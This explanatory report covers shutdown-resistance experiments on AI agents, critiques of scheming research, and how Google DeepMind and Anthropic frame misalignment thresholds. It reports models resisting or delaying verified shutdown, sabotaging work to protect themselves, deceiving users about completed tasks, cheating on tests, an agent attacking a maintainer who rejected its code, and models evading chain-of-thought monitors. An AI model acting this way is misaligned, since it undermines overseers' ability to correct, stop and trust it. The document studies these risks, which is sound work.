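Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already raised a more general version of this problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews studies of "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

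Summerfield and colleagues argued that many of the scheming studies relied on anecdotes, many lacked hypotheses and control conditions, few had a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and researchers often described their results in exaggerated terms. They wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously, and they did not argue that scheming was impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

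Their complaint about theory applies directly to the shutdown tests. A model told both to finish its problems and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and the researcher can then report that it sometimes tries to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggested repeating such an experiment with a harmless cover story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert but also informing it that another is better. If the model switches between the desserts, it has shown the same behaviour, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity.

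The dessert comparison fits Palisade's first runs well but the later ones less well. The later prompts said that shutdown came before everything else, so a model that still resisted was not wavering between two equal instructions. The cause may still be ordinary, such as a habit from training, but the comparison covers only resistance that comes from ambiguous instructions.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers accepted much of the critique in an online reply. The researcher agreed that measuring how likely a model is to misbehave requires good controls, because it is trivially easy to get a model to show almost any tendency by asking for it. Red-teaming, in which testers search for failures, is different because a single counterexample disproves a developer's claim that its model *always* follows certain rules, however strange the situation that produced it. The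 researcher also rejected the complaint about mental language, arguing that describing a model's beliefs and goals is often the most accurate way to describe its behaviour.

Palisade's result disproved any claim that OpenAI's models would reliably accept shutdown when told to. It did not establish how often they would refuse in general, which setting a threshold usually requires.

Summerfield and colleagues recommended that researchers systematically vary how direct, conflicting and ambiguous their instructions are, and test propensity and capability separately. *SchemeArena* (2026) attempts this kind of design. One set of tests examines the conditions under which an agent schemes without being asked, and another measures how well it can scheme when given guidance. A separate comparison checks whether scheming in a model's written reasoning leads to scheming in its actions. The published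 experiments use older models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their realism is limited because another model invents the outputs of all the tools.

### Repeating the test on newer models

Palisade released its code, which let others check the original result. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project from December 2025 in which a participant reran the test on o4-mini with the shutdown instruction in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of Palisade's 1,000. The two figures are compatible given the small sample. With Google DeepMind's wording, resistance fell to zero. This is good evidence that both Palisade and Google DeepMind reported their results correctly, but it covers only one model from early 2025.

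*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of 2026 models. It takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at some point, inserts a request to stop, and tests what the model does next. The request might be a message that a manager has ordered a halt, for example, or that the agent has nearly used up its budget. The study ran 63,000 evaluations of seven models, using two coding benchmarks and recorded sessions with real developers.

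They also addressed an ambiguity that Palisade's test had left open. An attacker could plant a stop request, so a sensible agent should be suspicious of one. In the main test, the model could therefore check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of cases on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on the other and 1.4 percent in the developer sessions.

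The researchers also ran the benchmarks without the signature check, and in a further test they hid a fake stop request in the files or data that the agent was reading. The results on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, show how much the check mattered:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
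| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 looks like one of the worst models in the third column and the best in the second. Reasonable caution probably explains a good deal of its 23 percent, since it also ignored nearly all the fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a low failure rate in both conditions, but it stopped for most of the fake requests too, so part of its good score may come from obeying anyone.

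In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion does not explain all of them. In one benchmark run, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Palisade and Google DeepMind both found something similar in 2025, when models put off stopping because they had work to finish.

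The wording of the message still changed the results. In the developer sessions, Qwen ignored 18 percent of plain requests to stop, while all seven models together ignored only 0.3 percent of messages saying that the task had been cancelled. A developer could account for this by choosing a varied set of requests in advance and reporting the worst result along with the average.

The setting was also more realistic than a maths quiz. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. The benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. But the developer sessions had scored 0.43 before the researchers inserted the stop request, so the request made them look much more like tests. The judges' scores also don't show whether the tested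 models recognised the evaluation.

These figures cannot be compared directly with Palisade's. Grok 4 resisted in most of Palisade's runs and Grok 4.6 almost never failed to stop in this test, but Palisade counted interference with a shutdown mechanism, while this test counted any failure to stop when asked. Biyani and colleagues did not give the models a chance to prevent the request from arriving, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would have scored as perfectly compliant. They also tested only goals that the model had received in its instructions, so the results are weak evidence about a model with a harmful goal left over from training.

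### From staying on to severe harm

Even a reliable rate of shutdown resistance would not have given a developer a threat model, because any severe harm would have to come from what the agent did after avoiding shutdown. Palisade measured only whether models resisted shutdown during a maths quiz. The experiment does not show whether they would resist more or less often while doing something harmful.

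Thorstad makes a similar objection. He argues that the inference from Palisade's result to catastrophe is weak because the task involved no significant harm, Palisade ran a single study of a single task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions made the behaviour disappear. The point about Grok 4 is the least convincing. It fits the figures for instructions in the user's message, but codex-mini and o4-mini also resisted at substantial rates after being told to accept shutdown. His objection that the task involved no significant harm is much harder to answer.

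In July 2025 Palisade judged that the models it tested posed no significant threat, because they could not carry out long-term plans and did poorly on research tasks lasting more than about an hour. That judgment became much less reassuring seven months later, when GPT-5.3-Codex could do long-running work. A developer that treats a model as safe because of such limits has to keep testing whether they still hold.

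Later demonstrations have brought the behaviour closer to the real world but have not shown it causing severe harm. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, from February 2026, tested a language model controlling a robot dog that was patrolling a room. When the model saw a person press the shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, and the worst outcome was that the dog kept walking. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it.

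Anthropic (2026) looked for more damaging behaviour, using simulations to search for serious misalignment in models from six companies. On its Alignment Science Blog, it called the results a snapshot of its research and also described a case outside the laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force them to change their mind. This case answers a common objection to this research, that the situations are staged, but the harm was still far below the bar for severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

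### Whether the motive matters

An operator may not care why an agent keeps working after being told to stop. On this view, Palisade found a defect whether or not the models have a survival drive. OpenAI lists the ability to turn an agent off as a property its systems should have. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, said that companies don't want models misbehaving like this even in contrived scenarios, and that the results show where safety techniques fall short.

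A critic in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post argued that the innocent explanation is itself the worrying one, because almost any task is easier to complete if the agent stays on. A capable model will therefore keep concluding that it should stay on, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. A developer can write a prompt that forbids resisting shutdown, but can't write one for every other unwanted shortcut the model might find. A defender of the post replied that it matters a great deal whether a model picked up its goal from the user or has it in every context, because people are still in control if a sentence in the system prompt reliably overrides the goal.

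In the 2026 results, adding a signature check and clear options for responding sharply reduced the failure rate for most models, which supports the view that better instructions prevent many failures. But some models ignored requests they had just confirmed as genuine, and no reasonable reading of those requests would justify ignoring them.

The view that motive is irrelevant is therefore reasonable when the agent knows who is asking it to shut down. When the agent doesn't know, ignoring motive would favor the wrong models. A developer that trained only for a low failure rate could end up with an agent that any stranger can switch off by leaving a message in a file, which would be dangerous in some jobs, such as defending a network.

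The reason a model resists shutdown still matters for predicting its later behavior. If it resists because of an unclear prompt, the developer can fix the prompt and expect the problem to stay fixed in similar situations. If it resists because training rewarded finishing tasks above all else, the same habit may turn up elsewhere, for instance as cheating on tests. If it has a goal of its own, it may behave well in the evaluation and resist later. The developer would need to respond differently to the same 5 percent failure rate in each case.

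A developer could still set a modest standard for reliability without settling any of this. Before a new model goes on sale, the developer could require it to obey nearly every verified stop request in replayed user sessions and ignore nearly every forged one. The rule would catch a regression between model versions. It would also have to specify the software around the model, because Fable 5 would pass the first requirement with a signature check and fail it without one.

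## Google's move from an exploratory level to a tracked one

Google DeepMind defines its misalignment threshold by a model's ability to undermine human control without its overseers noticing, whereas a shutdown test measures how a model tends to behave. The company wrote the definition in February 2025 and has barely changed the wording since. In September 2025 it called the threshold exploratory and attached no conditions for release, but in April 2026 it made the threshold part of its release process.

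### From autonomy to instrumental reasoning

The first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did not cover misalignment. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) listed four areas where future models seemed most likely to pose severe risks: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research. In the autonomy area, Google mainly aimed to assess how far people with harmful intentions could use an autonomous model, rather than whether the model might act against its developer's wishes. The company treated alignment as a separate research programme that the framework would complement.

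Version 1 introduced the Critical Capability Level, or CCL. Google sets a CCL by tracing the main paths to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. When the company turned to misalignment, it used the same method, so it asked which abilities a model would need to escape control, not whether the model was inclined to try.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dropped autonomy as a separate area and added deceptive alignment, which it defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. It took no position on how likely this was. It set two critical capability levels (CCLs) for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out which steps would serve a goal.

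A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without added protections, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness means the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in. Stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. This definition is cautious because a model can reach the level without anyone showing that it can undermine control.

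Google's response to a Level 1 model was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company believed this would be effective. A model at Level 2 could undermine control even under such monitoring, and Google had no response to that beyond continuing its research.

The levels matched two safety cases that Google expected developers to write. If a model was below Level 1, the developer could argue that it was incapable of seriously undermining control. If the model had reached Level 1, the developer could argue that the monitor would catch any malicious behaviour, and would have to support this with a control evaluation, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour past the monitor. A model would reach Level 2 when neither argument worked. Both arguments hold even if the model is trying to undermine control, so developers can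 make them without measuring its propensities.

Version 2 also said that Google might pause a model's release or further development if it lacked adequate protections. The company left that sentence out of later versions.

### The inability argument

Google DeepMind researchers developed the argument from incapability in detail. Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, applied it to scheming. Their reasoning runs as follows:

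1. The most important ways for a model to cause severe harm by scheming are to sabotage code, research or decisions.
2. Any of these would take both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human, which they set at the 95th percentile of human ability.
3. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. The model is therefore almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

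Lacking one ability is enough. A model with excellent situational awareness would still pass if it were clumsy at hiding what it did.

Phuong and colleagues proposed five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In a stealth test called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works as a customer support agent and must resolve as many tickets as possible. It can go faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to figure out how the checks work and break the rules only when it won't be caught. In Max Tokens, a test of situational awareness, a configuration setting limits the model's output to less than the task requires. The model can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes its own settings.

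Phuong and colleagues ran the tests on the leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and found no concerning level of either ability.

The argument's main advantage is that it works whatever the model's goals are. An outside assessment, *DeepMind safety case review*, credits it with avoiding the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned, and calls it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing frontier models. The review also notes that the evidence comes from proxy tasks. A model that can't outwit a ticket-checking system probably can't outwit Google's security staff, but that inference depends on how well the tasks represent real sabotage.

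The argument is also limited to covert harm. An agent needs no stealth to misread an instruction and delete a company's records. Phuong and colleagues were not trying to rule out such accidents, but a developer that relied on the argument alone would miss them.

A model might also fail the tests on purpose. The argument is partly protected against this, because a model must recognise a test before it can sandbag strategically, and that takes situational awareness. The protection is weakest near the threshold, where a model may have just enough situational awareness to hide how much it has.

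The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing, noted that Google's scheming tests focused on capabilities and not propensities. Google chose this focus deliberately for the inability argument, but it meant that the argument would stop working once models became capable enough. Google would then need other evidence.

### Exploratory status and Gemini 3 Pro

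Google DeepMind kept the definitions of both instrumental reasoning levels in version 3 of the framework, from September 2025, but reduced their standing. It put them in a section headed "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)" and called the section "illustrative only". It now described monitoring a model's reasoning as one possible protection, after describing it as an effective one in version 2. It also left misalignment off its list of identified risk domains, citing its exploratory nature in a footnote.

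Version 3 was the first to summarise Google's risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which Google treats a model's risk as low enough to proceed. Google set criteria for misuse and machine learning research but said it had none for the misalignment levels. A model could therefore have reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 without triggering any rule about whether Google could release it.

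Google also addressed some misalignment risk elsewhere in the same version. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a model able to speed up AI research could be dangerous if it acted without direction, particularly since companies would probably use it to build other AI systems. Google therefore required a safety case before large-scale internal use of any model that reached a CCL for machine learning research. Flynn and colleagues also wrote that the framework now addressed future models that might interfere with people's ability to shut them down. Their post appeared after Palisade reported its first shutdown results, but Google did not mention shutdown in the definition of either instrumental reasoning level.

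Google still tested Gemini 3 Pro for stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) says the model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges (elsewhere, the report gives the number of stealth challenges as five). The model did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did notably better on two situational awareness challenges but much worse on a stealth challenge called Oversight Pattern. Google concluded that the model had not reached Level 1 and therefore could not have reached Level 2.

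The company said it still had no acceptance criteria for these levels because the research and the testing methods were "nascent" compared with its approach to machine learning research. It also did not say what score would mean a model had reached the level. Scores of 3 out of 11 and 1 out of 4 seem low enough to conclude that the model had not reached it, but a reader can't tell whether 6 out of 11 and 2 out of 4 would have changed that conclusion.

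Google has a more developed threshold for cyber risk. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for the previous generation. This put it above Google's alert threshold, which is set somewhat below the CCL to give warning. Google then tested the model on 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks. It solved none of them from start to finish, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. Google reported no alert threshold for stealth or situational awareness.

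Outside testers found that, in certain limited circumstances, Gemini 3 Pro showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception", which in these tests meant deceiving a user or developer about what it had done. Google's experts agreed that such deception could occasionally occur in real use and affect users. But they judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause it.

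This is an example of the inability argument. The testers had direct evidence of a bad tendency, but it did not change the classification because the model was too weak. Google's reasoning is sound for severe covert harm. It does little to protect a user whose agent has lied about finishing a task, and it would have offered no protection if a later model had kept the tendency and gained the abilities this one lacked.

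Google also checked whether the model's reasoning was still understandable to its monitors. By its measures, 99.98 percent of the reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 percent appeared informative about the model's output. This mattered because chain-of-thought monitoring was the only protection the company had named for a Level 1 model. But a readable transcript can still leave something out, so the figures don't establish that a monitor would catch a model trying to hide its plans.

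### The tracked level in version 3.1

On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added a lower tier of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). TCLs cover harm that is significant but falls short of the severe harm covered by Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google created one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for "Stealth and Situational Awareness". The second TCL has the same definition as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, except for one verb.

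| | Version 2 (February 2025) | Version 3 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |
| Situational awareness | Ability to "work out and use" relevant details of its deployment | Same | Ability to "discover and use" them |
| Stealth | Ability to circumvent basic oversight | Same | Same |
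| Condition | Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" | Same | Same |
| Harm at stake | Severe | Severe, for illustration only | Significant but not severe |
| Response | Automated monitoring in high-stakes deployments | Monitoring "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments | Periodic risk assessments, and safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| Condition for release | A safety case, as a future plan | None | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
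| Level above it | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | None for stealth |

Several things now follow when a model reaches the level:

- Google periodically assesses the residual risk, meaning the misalignment risk that remains with protections in place. It may take into account the model's propensities, its capabilities and the company's defences against misaligned models.
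- The assessment covers high-risk internal deployments, where employees use a model for work that could enable a severe threat. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research.
- If Google judges the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.
- Before an external release or a high-risk internal deployment, the "appropriate governance function" within Google has to decide that the residual risk is acceptable.

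In version 3, Google applied its internal rules to large-scale deployments. Including internal use based on the type of work is an improvement, because a few engineers using a misaligned model to write security software could do more damage than thousands of employees using it to summarise meetings.

Other consequences still apply only to CCLs. Google does not have to write a safety case for a model that reaches a TCL, and it sets no alert threshold to warn that a model is approaching one. Its stated aim of informing governments about an unmitigated risk to public safety also applies only to CCLs. Development can continue whatever the result of the assessment, though this is also true for a model that reaches a CCL.

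Google gave the capability acceptance criteria and put it inside a recognised risk domain, which it renamed "ML R&D and Misalignment". But Google had previously called the capability a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the label for severe harm, and now associates it with a lesser degree of harm. For severe misalignment risk, Google relies on its CCLs for models that greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research.

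The inability argument is one way to explain the lower tier. Phuong and colleagues argued that severe harm would require top human-level stealth, whereas a model meets Google's definition if it can get around *basic* oversight. A model could therefore reach the TCL without being stealthy enough for severe sabotage. However, Google has not made this connection, and "significantly undermining human control" is an odd way to describe a less than severe harm.

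Dropping Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 is harder to justify. It described a model that could undermine control even while Google was monitoring its reasoning, and Google had promised research on how to respond. Version 3.1 contains neither the level nor a replacement for it, so Google no longer has a threshold for when this monitoring, its main protection, fails.

### Where propensity enters

Once a model has reached the TCL, Google can accept the risk either because the protections are good enough or because the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. Good evidence about the model's behaviour can therefore be enough even if the protections are weak. At the CCLs for machine learning research, Google considers propensities only as part of judging whether the protections are adequate, so such evidence can't be enough by itself.

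However, propensity matters only after a model reaches the level. Google deems the risk below it acceptable because the model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to harm. Under this part of the framework, a model like Gemini 3 Pro, with a known tendency to deceive but low stealth scores, would pass without a propensity assessment.

Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two methods for measuring propensity, or how likely a model is to misbehave when people are honestly trying to get useful work out of it. The researchers therefore had to avoid instructing the model to scheme.

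The first method, Gram, uses AI to simulate many workplaces where an agent could commit sabotage. An automated auditor builds each scenario from a short description and plays it out over many turns. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of these scenarios, and in up to 8 percent when the auditor was red-teaming them. Reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. Replying to a reader's question, one of the researchers attributed the increase to a mix of greater capability, weaker alignment and greater willingness to role-play, in unknown proportions.

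The researchers attributed much of the sabotage to overeagerness and role-playing. In one scenario, a model was summarising a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sometimes altered the work to protect itself. An "investigator" agent then varied the prompt to find out why. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2 percent to 0.2 percent. Also removing phrases that described the model as a powerful AI in a sandboxed environment reduced it further.

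The researcher who replied to readers argued that a model whose behaviour depends so heavily on trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, rather than a sound model given a bad prompt, because people will never manage to avoid all such phrases. This argument is persuasive for a widely used product. But the model's dependence on these phrases also means that a propensity rate depends on how often the test includes them. The researcher similarly said that an overall figure for the effect of evaluation awareness would be very sensitive to the choice of scenarios.

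The second method is more realistic but less varied. The researchers gave Gemini coding tasks from Google's own alignment research. They planted no weaknesses in the code, but the tasks themselves offered an opportunity for sabotage. In one, the model reviewed a series of changes that included an upgrade to the system Google uses to detect scheming. Only a model trying to avoid detection would have a reason to look for an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The researchers call these tests honeypots, after the decoy systems that security staff use to catch intruders, and argue that unprompted sabotage in one is strong evidence of misalignment.

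The researchers also gave the models hidden goals, such as winning legal personhood for language models, and prompts that encouraged them to act more independently. They concluded that current Gemini models did not appear "coherently misaligned", but that people could prompt them into sophisticated scheming, and that overeagerness created real risks when the models worked autonomously.

Evaluation awareness remained a problem. When Gemini recognised a scenario as a test, it usually behaved better, but it sometimes behaved worse because it decided that the scenario tested its ability to deceive and that it should pass. A reader pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had found much higher awareness in similar tests by asking a model to tell a test transcript from a real one. Google had not tried this method. The researcher expected it to produce a higher figure for Gemini too, but thought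 the result would overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted.

Gram's 2 to 3 percent cannot be compared directly with Google's "very unlikely" standard. The percentage is how often models misbehaved in scenarios that gave them an opportunity, while the standard concerns how likely it is that a model has the propensities needed for significant harm. A model that misbehaves in 3 percent of scenarios may be overeager and have no such propensity, and one that misbehaves in none of them may be waiting for a better opportunity. Google has to judge what the misbehaviour means, and it has not published a rate that would settle the question.

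### Gemini 4 Argon

Less than a year after Gemini 3 Pro's low scores, Google could no longer argue as easily that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 4 Argon card 13 October 2026, and the company also published a 217-page report on the model's safety and security. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without protections, was "approaching" three thresholds: two CCLs, for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, and the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL.

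The word "approaching" leaves some doubt about whether Argon reached the level. Google did much more in response than it had done for Gemini 3 Pro. It developed a platform for monitoring agents and responding to what they do, and it added assessments of loss-of-control risk, the model's alignment propensities, and how far Google DeepMind had automated its own AI research. Google said it was reporting more because AI capabilities were advancing rapidly.

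These assessments closely match the evidence that version 3.1 lists for a model at the TCL, which covers what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the company can defend itself. Misalignment, previously a line in a results table, had become a substantial part of Google's case for releasing a model.

Some of the findings also weaken that case. Mowshowitz reports that evaluation awareness was much higher in Argon than in earlier models, though he saw mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. He quotes reasoning in which Argon decides against hijacking a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon behaved well there, but an agent that refrains because it expects researchers to be watching might act differently when it thinks nobody is.

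Argon could also often get past chain-of-thought monitoring when it had a reason to, but doing so hurt its performance on hard tasks. This gives Google some protection, since the most dangerous forms of sabotage would presumably be hard. Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 had described this weakness in monitoring, but Google had removed that level from the framework six months earlier. To keep monitoring useful, Google does not train models directly against its monitors, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its bad intentions instead of losing them.

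Google released Argon in stages, starting with a group of trusted cyber defenders. According to the Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, it named four kinds of safeguard that it needed to strengthen as it widened access: monitoring for misalignment, defences against misuse, defences against malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, and sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run. Argon was already widely available about two weeks before Google announced its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at the end of October, the Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported. Cyber misuse was an equally obvious reason for caution, so the staged release is weak evidence that the misalignment threshold delayed anything.

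Google reported a propensity measure for Carbon based on real coding work by its own teams. Alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with intended instructions fell by almost 80 percent compared with Argon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). Actions that went beyond the scope of a task fell by 26 percent. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Carbon attempted to cheat 0.4 percent of the time and never succeeded.

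Evidence from everyday use avoids the artificial scenarios that made the shutdown experiments hard to interpret. But a fall of 80 percent means little without the starting rate. If serious alerts fell from 500 a week to 100, the remaining 100 would still be alarming, while a fall from five to one might be chance. The number of alerts also depends on the monitor, and a model that got better at avoiding the monitor would trigger fewer alerts.

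### What Google has not explained

Google has never said why it promoted the misalignment level. In the list of changes for version 3.1, it notes only that it merged the exploratory misalignment domain with machine learning research and set out a process for accepting the risk. In a short note added to the web page where Flynn and colleagues had announced version 3, the company wrote that the new tier would help it spot "less extreme risks sooner". That is a reason to have a lower tier in general, but it doesn't explain why Google thought stealth and situational awareness were ready for acceptance criteria in April when it had called the methods nascent in November.

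A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave a personal view of the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed the TCLs because they prompt a company to manage a risk before it becomes severe. But the reviewer called the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and said it was unclear which evaluations Google would use to decide whether a model had reached it. The reviewer considered the stealth level arguably the most important TCL to get right.

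Google had a method available, since it had already published tests and used them on Gemini 3 Pro. But outsiders can't check whether it applied the same standard to Argon unless it names its current tests in each model's report and says in advance what result would count as reaching the level. There is a case for leaving test names out of the framework itself, since models improve quickly and a fixed list would soon be too easy. Google had to replace its cyber challenges for that reason. Naming the tests in each model's report would avoid this problem.

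The vagueness matters more because Google makes every decision itself. The GovAI reviewer objected that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when the company will involve outside experts. Google acknowledges in the framework that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the whole industry's shift towards overall judgements, arguing that such judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that treats safety as a formality. Mowshowitz complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything", but thought the leading companies' practical decisions had been reasonable so far.

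Google may have promoted the level for several reasons. Its propensity research may have given it enough confidence to use such evidence in decisions. It may have expected its next models to have the relevant abilities, and Argon's results suggest they nearly did. New legal duties in Europe and California may have encouraged it to define how it accepts misalignment risk. The GovAI reviewer presumed that Google merged misalignment with machine learning research because the two have similar threat models and need similar protections.

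The lower tier may have made the change possible. A CCL requires a safety case, and Google would have struggled to write a convincing one with methods it considered immature. A TCL requires only a proportionate assessment, which can combine imperfect capability tests, imperfect propensity tests and whatever the company knows about its defences. OpenAI's criteria had no equivalent tier in 2025, because any risk without tests that closely tracked severe harm stayed on the research list. The TCL lets Google act on weaker evidence, but its threshold leaves most of the decision to the company's own judgement.

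## Anthropic's written risk assessments in place of a single test score

Google considers a model's tendencies only once the model's abilities reach a set level, whereas Anthropic assesses misalignment every three to six months, regardless of its models' test scores. In each assessment, called a Risk Report, Anthropic argues for a conclusion about the overall risk, using test results as one kind of evidence among several. Anthropic adopted this approach partly because it was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed the threshold that would have required such an argument.

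### Misalignment in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The early versions paired levels of capability with levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

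In practice these rules mostly affected misuse. They addressed misalignment through a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two, and a model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them. Like Google's thresholds, this one depended on ability, and the policy set no pass mark for misalignment itself.

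In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised at the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In the same month, OpenAI decided that its misalignment safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, although it had no good test of the ability in question. Anthropic took the more cautious course, but writing a report also takes much less work than adding safeguards.

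Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 dropped its commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic reasoned that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Encode's Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral promise to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the change was necessary for flexibility. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The version now in force still commits it to delay in some circumstances. For example, if Anthropic is about to develop a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment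 as needed. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a separate threshold for misalignment. An AI system meets it if people rely on it heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Google's threshold depends only on ability, but a model could cross Anthropic's without being retrained if Anthropic gave it more access.

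Anthropic recommends that every developer of a system that meets the threshold make a "strong argument" that the system will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be simple and rely on the model's limited abilities. Later it will probably need some combination of restricted access, monitoring, proof that the model can't do irreversible damage unnoticed, and evidence that it is not prone to deception or sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It does commit to describing its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk.

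The trigger for writing about misalignment has therefore changed twice:

| Rule | What triggers an assessment | What Anthropic writes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in force from March 2025 | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research work | An affirmative case that it has mitigated misalignment risks |
| Promise made with Opus 4.5 | A new frontier model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 | A sabotage risk report |
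| Version 3.4 | Three to six months have passed | A Risk Report on all public models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Version 3.4, between reports | Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal one poses significantly more risk | An analysis of that model |

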